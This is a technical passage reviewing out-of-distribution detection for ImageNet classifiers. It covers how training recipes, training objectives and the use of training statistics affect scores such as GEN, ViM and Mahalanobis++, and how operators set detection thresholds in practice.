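A training recipe includes every training choice except the architecture and the image collection, such as the loss, target probabilities, image augmentation and number of epochs. Comparisons between published classifiers usually don't separate the effect of the recipe from that of the architecture. For example, DeiT and ResNet-50-D have different recipes, but they also differ in whether their features can be negative, and that difference alone may make ASH fail.

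Krumpl and colleagues therefore kept the architecture (ResNet-50) and the training images (ImageNet-1K) fixed. All their classifiers have the same size and the same kind of features, and none of them saw a larger collection that might contain the OOD classes. The 56 sets of weights fall into six groups:

- the original recipe
- 15 from a series on adversarial training, which uses deliberately perturbed images
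- 22 with other ways of altering the training images
- 7 with contrastive or self-supervised training, plus a classification layer added afterwards
- 10 newer recipes that combine several techniques to raise accuracy
- 1 with random spatial filters that training leaves alone

The eight OOD sets fall into four categories: near and far (together the same five sets as in OpenOOD v1.5), extreme (handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing) and synthetic (artificial images that imitate problems such as sensor failures).

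Most training recipes change several things at once, so the study can't isolate the effect of each change. It also has only one set of weights per recipe, so it can't measure the variation between training runs. The adversarial series provides a rough check on that variation because it includes a classifier trained with a perturbation of zero, which amounts to ordinary training. That classifier's average AUROC is 88.90%, against 89.07% for the original weights, so gaps of a few tenths of a point probably mean little.

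### Detection improves with accuracy, then declines

The table shows some of the 56 classifiers in order of accuracy. Krumpl and colleagues averaged AUROC and FPR95 over all 21 detectors and eight OOD sets. All values are percentages.

| Recipe | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, largest perturbation | 54.55 | 70.62 | 73.24 |
| MoCo v3 (self-supervised), 100 epochs | 68.99 | 84.11 | 50.33 |
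| MoCo v3, 1,000 epochs | 74.62 | 85.58 | 49.76 |
| Original | 76.19 | 89.07 | 42.05 |
| timm A3 | 77.45 | 79.07 | 72.55 |
| AugMix | 77.63 | 89.72 | 40.78 |
| timm A2 | 79.86 | 86.74 | 55.11 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92 | 74.33 | 62.90 |

(timm and TorchVision are public software libraries that publish trained classifiers.)

Up to the original recipe's accuracy of 76.19%, more accurate classifiers tend to detect OOD images better, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Adversarial training accounts for much of this range. Above 76.19%, the correlation is −0.082, which Krumpl and colleagues describe as a slight decline. Over the whole range it is 0.04, so a test for a straight trend would show almost nothing. The same rise and fall appears when they count only correctly classified ID images, so differences in the classifiers' error rates don't fully explain it.

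Among the most accurate classifiers, the typical drop in OOD detection is more than "slight". The correlation of −0.082 appears to count every combination of classifier, detector and OOD set as a separate data point, so the large differences between detectors and between test sets obscure the trend. With one average AUROC per classifier, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC is about −0.58 among the 27 classifiers with at least 76.19% accuracy. The nine classifiers above 79% accuracy have an average AUROC of 81.95%, seven points below the original recipe, and all nine score below it.

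Accuracy is still a poor predictor of any one classifier's AUROC. AugMix and timm A3 differ by 0.2 points in accuracy but by more than ten in AUROC. TorchVision 2 has the highest accuracy of the 56 classifiers and the second-lowest AUROC, about the same as that of an adversarially trained classifier with only 56.15% accuracy.

### How much depends on the pairing

Krumpl and colleagues also split the variance in AUROC among the OOD category, the classifier, the detector and their combinations. The OOD category accounts for the largest share, 34.22%, because near-OOD images are hard for every classifier and detector. The combination of classifier and detector is next at 21.05%. This share would be zero if changing the training recipe shifted every detector's AUROC by the same amount. The classifier alone accounts for 9.69% and the detector alone for 7.08%, so knowing only the detector doesn't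 help much in predicting performance.

Without the near-OOD sets, the share for the pairing rises to about a third. Most detectors do badly on near-OOD images with every recipe, so a good or bad match makes less difference there. Choosing a score to suit the classifier therefore matters most when the OOD images look quite different from the known classes.

### Which scores keep their place?

Krumpl and colleagues ranked the 21 detectors by AUROC on each classifier, then averaged each detector's ranks. A detector that was no better or worse than the others would average 11. SCALE comes first with an average of 5.15 (95% confidence interval 4.08 to 6.22). GRAM averages 6.54 (5.84 to 7.24). Krumpl and colleagues put both GRAM and NNGuide in second place, and ASH and fDBD are close behind.

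GRAM, NNGuide and fDBD need training data. At least eight of the 21 detectors don't: MSP, MaxLogit, energy, GEN, ODIN, GradNorm, ASH and SCALE. Of these eight, SCALE and ASH have the best mean ranks. The order of the other six is unclear because the paper and its supplement plot the mean ranks and AUROCs of GEN, MSP and energy without listing the values. The text adds only that MSP ranks low on average.

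SCALE leads, although Krumpl and colleagues single out SCALE and ReAct as detectors whose performance declines markedly at high classifier accuracy. SCALE can still lead because many of the 56 recipes are close to the original one, where it performs well. A collection with more recipes like TorchVision 2 could have a different leader.

GEN's AUROC declines negligibly at high accuracy, although, like MSP's, it falls steeply on the least accurate classifiers. Part of GEN's stability may come from tuning. Krumpl and colleagues chose γ and M for each classifier from 42 combinations, using held-out images that included OOD ones, while MSP, MaxLogit and energy had nothing to tune. They tried γ values up to 10, although the derivation of GEN covers only values between 0 and 1. With the published settings of γ = 0.1 and M = 100, the decline at high accuracy may be larger.

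### What label smoothing does to the logits

Many newer training recipes soften the targets, and label smoothing is the simplest way to do this. Ordinary training always pushes the true class's logit up, but with label smoothing at the usual setting of 0.1, training pushes it back down once that class's probability exceeds 0.9001.

An image that fits the smoothed targets exactly has the logit gap of 9.1 mentioned earlier. If the mean logit is zero, its scores are easy to work out:

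- MSP is 0.90.
- MaxLogit is 9.1.
- Energy is 9.2.

Without label smoothing, an easy image might have a top logit and an energy of 20, well above those of OOD images. Smoothing removes this lead, which hurts detection by energy most. When all 1,000 logits are zero, the classifier has no preference, yet energy is already log 1,000, or 6.9. With smoothing, a perfect prediction raises it by only 2.3, to 9.2.

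Suppose an OOD image produces logits that follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Its largest logit will be around 6.5 and its MSP around 0.09, both well below the values for the perfectly fitted image. But its energy will be about 8.9, almost the same as 9.2, because energy combines all the logits, including many middling ones. On such classifiers, MSP should therefore do better than MaxLogit, and MaxLogit better than energy. They rank in this order by AUROC on DeiT in the GEN paper, but DeiT's training recipe combines label smoothing with blended images, so smoothing may not be the only cause.

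### What MixUp and CutMix do

MixUp trains on blends of two images and blends their labels in the same proportions. For a blend of 70% husky and 30% triceratops, the loss is lowest when the classifier assigns a probability of 0.7 to husky and 0.3 to triceratops. The gap between the two logits is then only log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and weights the two labels by area. The target includes triceratops even if the rectangle pasted from the triceratops picture contains only sky.

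Both recipes therefore train the classifier to make less confident predictions. This probably carries over to unblended images, because a faint blend or a patch of sky is hard to tell from an ordinary photograph. Lower confidence directly lowers MSP. If the top two probabilities change from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.7 and 0.3, MSP falls by 0.29 on a scale with a range of about 1. If the other classes stay at zero, GEN with γ = 0.1 only falls from −1.26 to −1.71, on a scale that runs to about −63. This may be another reason for GEN's small decline.

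Krumpl and colleagues' results suggest that blending labels does more harm than blending pixels. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between a classifier's top probability and its accuracy, in percentage points.

| Recipe | What it blends | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | nothing | 76.19 | 3.62 | 89.07 |
| AugMix | altered copies of one image, label unchanged | 77.63 | 1.88 | 89.72 |
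| PixMix, 90 epochs | an image with abstract patterns, label unchanged | 77.43 | 1.49 | 88.07 |
| RegMixup | two images and labels, alongside ordinary training | 76.69 | 2.94 | 88.14 |
| MixUp | two images and their labels | 77.55 | 20.40 | 84.13 |
| CutMix | two images and their labels | 78.62 | 18.79 | 79.65 |
| TorchVision 2 | both of the above, plus label smoothing and more | 80.92 | 41.27 | 74.33 |

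The RegMixup row is the most informative. RegMixup uses the same blended images as MixUp but adds their loss to the ordinary loss on unblended images, and it avoids most of the damage MixUp causes.

If TorchVision 2 is underconfident throughout, its calibration error implies an average top probability of only about 40%, while it labels 80.92% of images correctly. Dividing the logits by a temperature below 1 would raise its confidence but can't change MaxLogit's FPR95, which is 30.62% with the original recipe, 57.70% with MixUp, 70.93% with CutMix and 77.52% with TorchVision 2. So besides producing smaller logits, the newer recipes make the scores of ID and OOD images overlap more.

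Calibration error doesn't predict detection performance in general either. timm D and timm C1 have calibration errors of 2.97 and 22.05 points, but almost the same AUROC (83.47% and 83.05%). SupCon, a contrastive recipe, has an AUROC of only 79.02% with a calibration error of 6.53 points, so softened labels can't fully explain poor detection.

### Why SCALE and ReAct lose their advantage

Krumpl and colleagues measured the penultimate-layer features of four classifiers, trained with the original recipe, MixUp, CutMix and TorchVision 2. With each successive classifier in this list, the features vary less from image to image and the feature vectors get shorter. The share of features close to zero (below 0.001) is more than a hundred times larger with TorchVision 2 than with the original recipe.

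ReAct relies on a pattern in the original network's features. Averaged over ID images, every feature has roughly the same value, while the averages for OOD images are lower and more uneven, with a few high values that ReAct clips. The pattern changes when the network is trained with MixUp, CutMix or TorchVision 2, and ReAct's FPR95 rises from 16.75% to 40.46%, 58.51% and 88.55%, respectively.

The many zeros may explain SCALE's result, though the paper doesn't test this. SCALE's factor, exp(S1/S2), depends on the ratio of the sum of all the features (S1) to the sum of the largest ones (S2). If nearly all the features outside the largest group are zero, S1 and S2 are almost equal for every image, so the factor is about 2.72 for both ID and OOD images. SCALE's score is then little more than the energy score.

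### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer searches for a small change to each training image that raises the loss, then trains on the changed image with its original label. The effect on detection depends on how large a change is allowed. In the series of models where the limit applies to the change's overall size across all pixels, the average AUROC stays between 88.4% and 88.9% for limits up to 0.1, but is 79.85% at a limit of 3 and 74.45% at 5.

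Krumpl and colleagues point out that this kind of training lowers accuracy and also narrows the gaps between logits. MSP and GEN depend on those gaps, which fits their steep fall on these classifiers. The lower accuracy also hurts, because at 54.55% accuracy the FPR95 threshold, which accepts 95% of ID images, must accept at least 89% of the misclassified ones. KNN and fDBD, which use distances in feature space, lose less.

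### Changing the loss itself

Nearly all the recipes above still train the final classifier with a loss on class probabilities. In *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026) compared cross-entropy, the standard objective, with three others on a ResNet-18, using five training runs for each. Average precision loss trains the network to rank images of a class above all others. Prototype loss replaces the logits with distances to a learned point per class. Triplet loss pulls images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. The table gives the results on ImageNet-200, in percent.

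| Objective | OOD score | Accuracy | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Shannon entropy | 86.66 | 83.54 | 91.16 |
| Average precision | Shannon entropy | 86.71 | 82.47 | 90.54 |
| Prototype | MSP | 86.07 | 80.78 | 89.73 |
| Triplet | distance to nearest training image | 68.12 | 74.44 | 84.70 |

Cross-entropy gave the best detection here, although the triplet and average precision losses did slightly better on CIFAR-10. Runs with the same objective typically differed by only 0.2 to 0.3 points, so the 1.1-point gap between cross-entropy and average precision on near-OOD images is probably real, even though the two classifiers are equally accurate.

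The training objective can change which of two simple scores works better. For both cross-entropy and prototype loss, Genç and colleagues tried MSP and Shannon entropy on held-out ID and OOD images and kept the better score. Entropy did better for cross-entropy on all three of their datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200), while MSP did better for prototype loss on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. The paper doesn't say by how much. Because the score changes along with the objective, the table compares combinations of objective and score and can't show the effect of the objective alone.

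### Beyond ResNet-50

Krumpl and colleagues ran a smaller test on four ViT-B/16 transformers, trained with different recipes but all only on ImageNet-1K. The transformers were more accurate than the ResNets but no better at detection on average. Detectors that reshape the features did much worse on the transformers than on the ResNets, while KNN, GRAM and relative Mahalanobis distance did not. Four classifiers are too few to show how detection varies with accuracy, and the results are given only as plots.

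Results on smaller label sets are consistent with this. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that the ranking of scores was related to the arrangement of the penultimate features even after they controlled for performance on ID images, so two classifiers with equal accuracy may need different scores.

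## What does doing without training data cost, and what data is still needed?

Someone who has the training images can choose from more scores. In the GEN paper's comparison across six classifiers, one of them, ViM, had an average AUROC of 90.45%, against 85.74% for GEN. Most of that gap comes from two of the four OOD sets and three of the six classifiers. GEN's operator still needs some data to set a threshold.

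### Four ways to use training images

KL matching averages the classifier's probabilities over the training images of each class. The average for class c is a template d_c, and a test image's score depends on its closest template:

S(x) = −min_c Σ_j p_j log(p_j / d_cj)

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the image's probabilities and the template, and it is zero if the two are equal. Suppose the husky template has probabilities of about 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for three similar breeds and 0.0001 each for triceratops and teapot. A photograph with 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 for the three breeds has a divergence of 0.02 from the template. An image with 0.40 for husky, 0.35 for triceratops and 0.25 for teapot has a divergence of 4.7. GEN gives both images the same score because it ignores which classes the probabilities belong to.

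Mahalanobis distance works on the penultimate features h. It needs the mean μ_c of each class's training features and one covariance matrix Σ shared by all classes:

S(x) = −min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to deviations in directions where the training features vary a lot. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), which introduced this score, computed it at several layers, changed the image slightly to bring it closer to the nearest class, and used logistic regression to weight the layers. Most later work uses only features from the penultimate layer.

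KNN makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale every feature vector to length 1, giving ĥ = h/‖h‖, and measure the distance to the k-th closest training image:

S(x) = −‖ĥ − ĥ_(k)‖

ViM adds a feature-based penalty to the energy score. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, first find the main directions in which the training features vary. The residual r is the part of a test image's features that lies outside those directions. Its length, multiplied by a constant α, becomes the logit of an invented "unknown" class. Ranking images by the probability of that class is equivalent to using

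S(x) = log Σ_c exp(z_c) − α‖r‖

The constant α is the average largest logit on training images divided by their average residual length. If those averages are 10 and 5, α is 2. Energy alone can't separate two images that both have an energy of 12, but if their residual lengths are 4 and 7, they score 4 and −2.

At test time, these methods need the stored statistics but not the training images. For a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features, the class means and covariance matrix contain about 6 million numbers, or 25 megabytes at ordinary precision. A developer who wanted to keep the images private could publish those statistics along with the weights. KNN needs about 10 gigabytes because it stores a feature vector for each of the 1.28 million training images.

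### Where the gap lies

Liu and colleagues tested KL matching, Mahalanobis distance and ViM, but not KNN. The table gives averages over six classifiers and four OOD sets, in percent.

| Score | Input at test time | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEN | probabilities | 85.74 | 54.53 |
| KL matching | probabilities | 85.07 | 55.11 |
| Residual alone | features | 87.42 | 53.02 |
| Mahalanobis | features | 88.95 | 50.52 |
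| ViM | features and logits | 90.45 | 44.33 |
| GEN × residual | features and probabilities | 90.55 | 44.21 |

GEN uses no training images and still does slightly better than KL matching. A customer who receives only probabilities would therefore gain little on average from having the training set. BiT is an exception, since KL matching lowers its FPR95 from 81.00% to 56.45%. The larger gains require both training statistics and access to the features.

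The gap between GEN and ViM also depends on the OOD images.

| OOD images | GEN, AUROC / FPR95 | ViM, AUROC / FPR95 | ViM's AUROC lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-O | 73.69 / 77.83 | 83.07 / 66.72 | 9.4 |
| Textures | 86.19 / 55.65 | 93.43 / 30.04 | 7.2 |
| OpenImage-O | 89.83 / 49.04 | 91.85 / 43.16 | 2.0 |
| iNaturalist | 93.27 / 35.59 | 93.47 / 37.41 | 0.2 |

ImageNet-O contains images that a ResNet-50 labelled with high confidence, which puts any score based on probabilities at a disadvantage. On Textures, the residual accounts for most of the performance, with an AUROC of 91.90% on its own. On iNaturalist, the residual reaches 89.41%, which is lower than GEN. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the residual doesn't measure which class an image resembles, while recognising unknown plants depends on subtle differences between classes.

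They also warn that a detector can do well on a narrow set such as Textures because it happens to suit that set's one theme. Of the nine scores they tried on BiT, the best beat the average by 10.52 points on Textures but by only 5.61 on OpenImage-O, which has no single theme. ViM's two-point lead on OpenImage-O is therefore probably a better guide to its advantage on varied incoming images than its lead on Textures.

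GEN was slightly ahead of ViM on the scene photographs of SUN and Places, with an AUROC of 83.89% against 83.50% and an FPR95 of 63.66% against 67.21%. Wang and colleagues report that the versions of these sets that Huang and Li selected contain many images that look no different from ID images. Liu and colleagues used versions without the overlapping classes, but some of these images may remain.

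### Why the cost depends on the classifier

The next table compares GEN and ViM on each classifier, averaged over the original four OOD sets.

| Classifier | Number of features | GEN, AUROC / FPR95 | ViM, AUROC / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | 2,048 | 80.00 / 81.00 | 90.53 / 42.50 |
| RepVGG | 2,560 | 81.33 / 66.00 | 87.65 / 50.95 |
| ResNet-50-D | 2,048 | 82.75 / 62.08 | 89.03 / 53.28 |
| Swin | 1,024 | 91.46 / 32.28 | 94.09 / 31.01 |
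| ViT-B/16 | 768 | 94.31 / 26.14 | 96.16 / 18.46 |
| DeiT | 768 | 84.61 / 59.68 | 85.28 / 69.81 |

On DeiT, ViM leads by only 0.7 points in AUROC, and its FPR95 is ten points worse than GEN's. An operator who wants to keep 95% of familiar images would do better with GEN on this model, even with the whole training set available.

ViM leads by more than six points on the networks with at least 2,048 features and by less than three on the others. This may be because the last layer discards more information in the wider networks. When it turns 2,048 features into 1,000 logits, the features can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without affecting any logit. An image can be unusual in those directions and still get ordinary probabilities. With 768 features, the logits and the layer's weights are usually enough to recover the features exactly.

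The three wide networks are also the three convolutional ones, so the cause could be architecture rather than width. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested both scores on 44 ImageNet classifiers, some of which help separate the two explanations. ViM's FPR95 was 11 to 12 points lower than GEN's on ordinary ResNets with 2,048 features. On ConvNeXtV2-B, a convolutional network with 1,024 features, the gap was only 1.8 points with ImageNet-1K training and 4.7 points after pretraining on ImageNet-21K. But on a ResNet-50 with contrastive training, ViM's FPR95 was 72.0% and GEN's was 53.5%, so the number of features can't be the whole explanation.

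GEN can also use the residual. Liu and colleagues multiply GEN's score, which is negative, by the residual's length:

S(x) = −‖r‖ · Σ_{j=1}^{M} p_(j)^γ (1 − p_(j))^γ

A longer residual makes the score more negative, so the image is rated less familiar. This product doesn't need ViM's constant α, because doubling every residual doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. On the original four sets, its average AUROC is 90.55%, practically equal to ViM's. On SUN and Places, its AUROC is 86.67%, three points higher than ViM's. But it needs all of ViM's training statistics except α, and on DeiT it raises GEN's FPR95 from 59.68% to 67.51%.

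Someone with the weights but no training images can still use some of the information that the logits lack. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier score, NuSA (null space analysis), that needs only the features and the weight matrix W. It divides the length of the part of h that affects the logits by the length of h. On BiT with Textures as the OOD set, NuSA had an AUROC of 95.50%, far above the 81.48% that Liu and colleagues measured for GEN. On iNaturalist it did worse than the residual, which scored only 76.93% in their test. NuSA would probably be useless on a network with 768 features, where every part of h usually affects the logits.

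### Mahalanobis++ and later results

Mahalanobis distance assumes that each class's features form a cloud of the same shape. Müller and Hein found that some networks violate this assumption badly, because the lengths of the feature vectors vary widely both between and within classes. On SwinV2-B, a newer version of Swin, images with short feature vectors got high familiarity scores whether they were ID or OOD.

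For example, suppose a class has a mean of (3, 0) and equal spread in every direction. The squared distance from the mean is 9 for an ID image with features (6, 0) and 5 for an OOD image with features (1, 1). The OOD image therefore ranks as more familiar, although its features point in a different direction from the mean.

Mahalanobis++ scales every feature vector to length 1 before computing the means, the covariance and the distances. In the example, the class mean and the ID image both become about (1, 0). The OOD image becomes (0.71, 0.71), with a squared distance of about 0.59, so it is now correctly placed farther from the class mean than the ID image.

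On SwinV2-B, this change lowered FPR95 on the near-OOD set NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%. It also fixed failures on simple artificial images, such as noise patterns and single-colour pictures, which often produce short feature vectors. With a vision transformer pretrained on images and captions, plain Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of at least 10% on 14 of 17 such tests, while Mahalanobis++ was below 10% on all 17.

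Averaged over the 44 classifiers and the five OOD sets of OpenOOD, FPR95 was 34.9% for Mahalanobis++, 41.9% for ViM, 42.5% for plain Mahalanobis distance, 43.6% for GEN and 48.9% for KNN. GEN was therefore within two points of ViM and did better than KNN, which stores the features of the entire training set. GEN also beat MaxLogit (49.0%), MSP (52.7%) and energy (53.0%), so its lead over those scores holds well beyond the original six classifiers. Scaling the features, as Mahalanobis++ does, failed to help on only three networks, two of which were vision transformers whose feature lengths already varied about as much as the method assumes.

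Müller and Hein also report results for each OOD set for ConvNeXtV2-B, SwinV2-B and DeiT3-B, all pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The table gives FPR95 averaged over these three networks.

| OOD images | MSP | GEN | ViM | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (near) | 65.7 | 56.9 | 66.4 | 57.2 |
| NINCO (near) | 50.2 | 37.3 | 44.2 | 30.8 |
| Textures | 55.0 | 41.6 | 37.4 | 32.4 |
| OpenImage-O | 34.5 | 18.7 | 14.8 | 11.0 |
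| iNaturalist | 20.9 | 8.7 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

GEN beats ViM on both near-OOD sets and equals Mahalanobis++ on SSB-hard. It also clearly beats MSP there, which LogitGap does not do on a ResNet-50. But the classes in SSB-hard come from ImageNet-21K, so these networks may have seen them in pretraining.

A more recent score, VarRatio, divides the variance of an image's distances to all the class means by its distance to the closest one:

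S(x) = log Var_c(d_c) − log min_c d_c

Here d_c is the squared Mahalanobis++ distance to class c. *Dataset identity, not novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) reports a better result than Mahalanobis++ on 16 of 17 networks, 11 trained on ImageNet and six on CIFAR-100. Scores based on training statistics are therefore still improving, and doing without those statistics now gives up more detection performance than the comparison with ViM suggests.

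### Setting the threshold

GEN computes its score without any familiar images, but an operator can't tell from the score alone which images to reject. A score of −50 could be normal for one classifier and unusually low for another. To set a cutoff, the operator has to run familiar images through the classifier and find the score that 95% of them exceed. Sun and colleagues point out that this step needs no OOD images.

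Setting the threshold doesn't take many familiar images. If the target is to reject 5% of familiar images, a threshold set with 1,000 of them will usually reject between about 3.7% and 6.4% of later ones. With 100 images, it could easily reject 2% or 9%. The images should resemble the ones the classifier will receive, since a threshold set on clean ImageNet photographs may reject far more than 5% of blurry pictures from a security camera. Training images are a poor choice even when they are available, because the classifier is usually more confident on them, which pushes the threshold too high.

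An operator without a collection of familiar images might set the threshold to reject the lowest-scoring 5% of incoming images. This does little harm if OOD images are rare. But suppose 2,000 out of 10,000 incoming images are OOD. A threshold set on familiar images would reject 5% of the 8,000 familiar images, or 400, and, at GEN's average FPR95, 909 of the OOD images. The 5% rule rejects only 500 images in total, so it accepts at least 1,500 of the 2,000 OOD images.

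Recalculating the threshold every day also keeps the operator from noticing a change in the share of OOD images, because the detector rejects 5% of the images whether none or half of them are OOD. With a fixed threshold set on familiar images, the rejection rate in the example rises from 5% to 13%. A dirty lens or a change in lighting could also raise the rate, but a rise gives the operator a reason to investigate.

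A practical solution is to have a person check a random sample of incoming images and remove the OOD ones before setting the threshold. They should keep familiar images that are blurred or hard to classify, since those images determine where the lowest 5% lies.

### Choosing settings without OOD images

GEN also has two settings, M and γ, which Liu and colleagues chose using the OOD test sets themselves. They acknowledge that this doesn't suit real applications, so they added SUN and Places.

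Lee and Kang measured how much such choices can inflate results, using a score that combines two Mahalanobis++ quantities with one adjustable constant. On ImageNet, choosing the constant on the OOD set used for testing gave an AUROC 0.52 points higher than choosing it on the other OOD sets. Choosing it on OpenOOD's separate validation images did not inflate the AUROC. Lee and Kang didn't test GEN's two settings, but if those behave similarly, choosing them on the test sets explains only part of GEN's 2.65-point lead over Shannon entropy.

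Fitting a detector on images from the same OOD set used to test it inflates the results much more when the detector is more flexible. Lee and Kang fitted a linear detector to the features, with one weight per feature. On ImageNet, its AUROC was 98.91% when the fitting and test images came from the same OOD set, and 91.65% when the fitting images came from other OOD sets. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 94.51% to 74.70%. The detector had largely learned to recognise a particular dataset, which doesn't help with a new kind of OOD image.

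Researchers have also tried to choose settings without real OOD images. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) leave out some of the training classes, retrain the classifier on the rest, and treat images from the missing classes as OOD. They repeat this with different random selections, find the settings that work best on average, and use them with the original classifier. On ImageNet, they leave out 50 to 300 classes at a time.

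They compared this method with two simpler substitutes for OOD images: random noise, and familiar images with small changes that raise the classifier's loss. The table shows AUROCs in percent for ASH, which has one setting, on a ResNet-50.

| Images used as OOD to tune ASH | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Real OOD images from OpenImage-O | 78.17 | 95.74 |
| Random noise | 77.84 | 94.12 |
| Altered familiar images | 78.19 | 95.60 |
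| Left-out classes | 78.22 | 95.26 |

For a detector with one setting, the choice of tuning data hardly matters here, so it is enough to alter some familiar images. Altering them requires gradients and correct labels but no retraining. The choice matters more for PLF, a detector with seven settings. Its near-OOD AUROC was 71.2% when tuned on noise and 78.1% when tuned on left-out classes. On far-OOD images, tuning on left-out classes gave 91.9%, compared with 95.3% for tuning on real OOD images.

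Leaving out classes also requires the training data and many training runs, so it can't help someone who has only a finished classifier. It may be unreliable even with the data. Lee and Kang tried it on CIFAR-100 and found that the chosen constant varied tenfold depending on which classes they left out. The resulting detector did worse than VarRatio, which has nothing to tune.

Mondal and colleagues didn't test GEN. An operator with no OOD images would have to keep GEN's published settings or tune them on noise images, which can be submitted through any interface that accepts pictures. The ASH results suggest that noise may be adequate for tuning a single setting, but noise looks so unlike a photograph that tuning on it may give the wrong values of M and γ.

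### What to expect in use

In the earlier example of 10,000 images, 100 of them OOD, a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images rejects 495 familiar images, however good the detector is. At GEN's average FPR95 of 54.53%, the detector also rejects about 45 OOD images, so only about 8% of the images it rejects are OOD.

| Detector | FPR95 | OOD images caught | Familiar images rejected | Alarms that are right |
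|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEN, average of six classifiers | 54.53% | 45 | 495 | 8.4% |
| ViM, average of six classifiers | 44.33% | 56 | 495 | 10.1% |
| GEN on BiT | 81.00% | 19 | 495 | 3.7% |
| GEN on Swin | 32.28% | 68 | 495 | 12.0% |
| A detector that catches every OOD image | 0% | 100 | 495 | 16.8% |

With the training statistics, the operator would catch about 11 more OOD images. Using Swin instead of BiT would catch 49 more without any training data. But even if the detector caught every OOD image, five out of six alarms would be false, because the threshold rejects one familiar image in 20 and familiar images are 99 times as common as OOD images.

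A lower threshold reduces the number of false alarms. If the detector accepted 99% of familiar images, it would reject only 99 of them. It would also catch fewer OOD images, but if it still caught 20, about 17% of its alarms would be correct. FPR95 doesn't measure how many OOD images it would catch at that threshold.

Some false alarms may still be useful, because a reviewer could correct images the classifier has mislabeled. The six classifiers mislabel about 17% of ImageNet's validation images, so many of the 495 rejected familiar images may have wrong labels.

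With the same threshold and FPR95, about half of the rejected images would be OOD if OOD images made up 10% of the input, but fewer than 1% would be if they made up only 0.1%. To estimate how common OOD images are, someone has to check a random sample of all incoming images, not just the rejected ones, because GEN accepts 55 of the 100 OOD images in the example.
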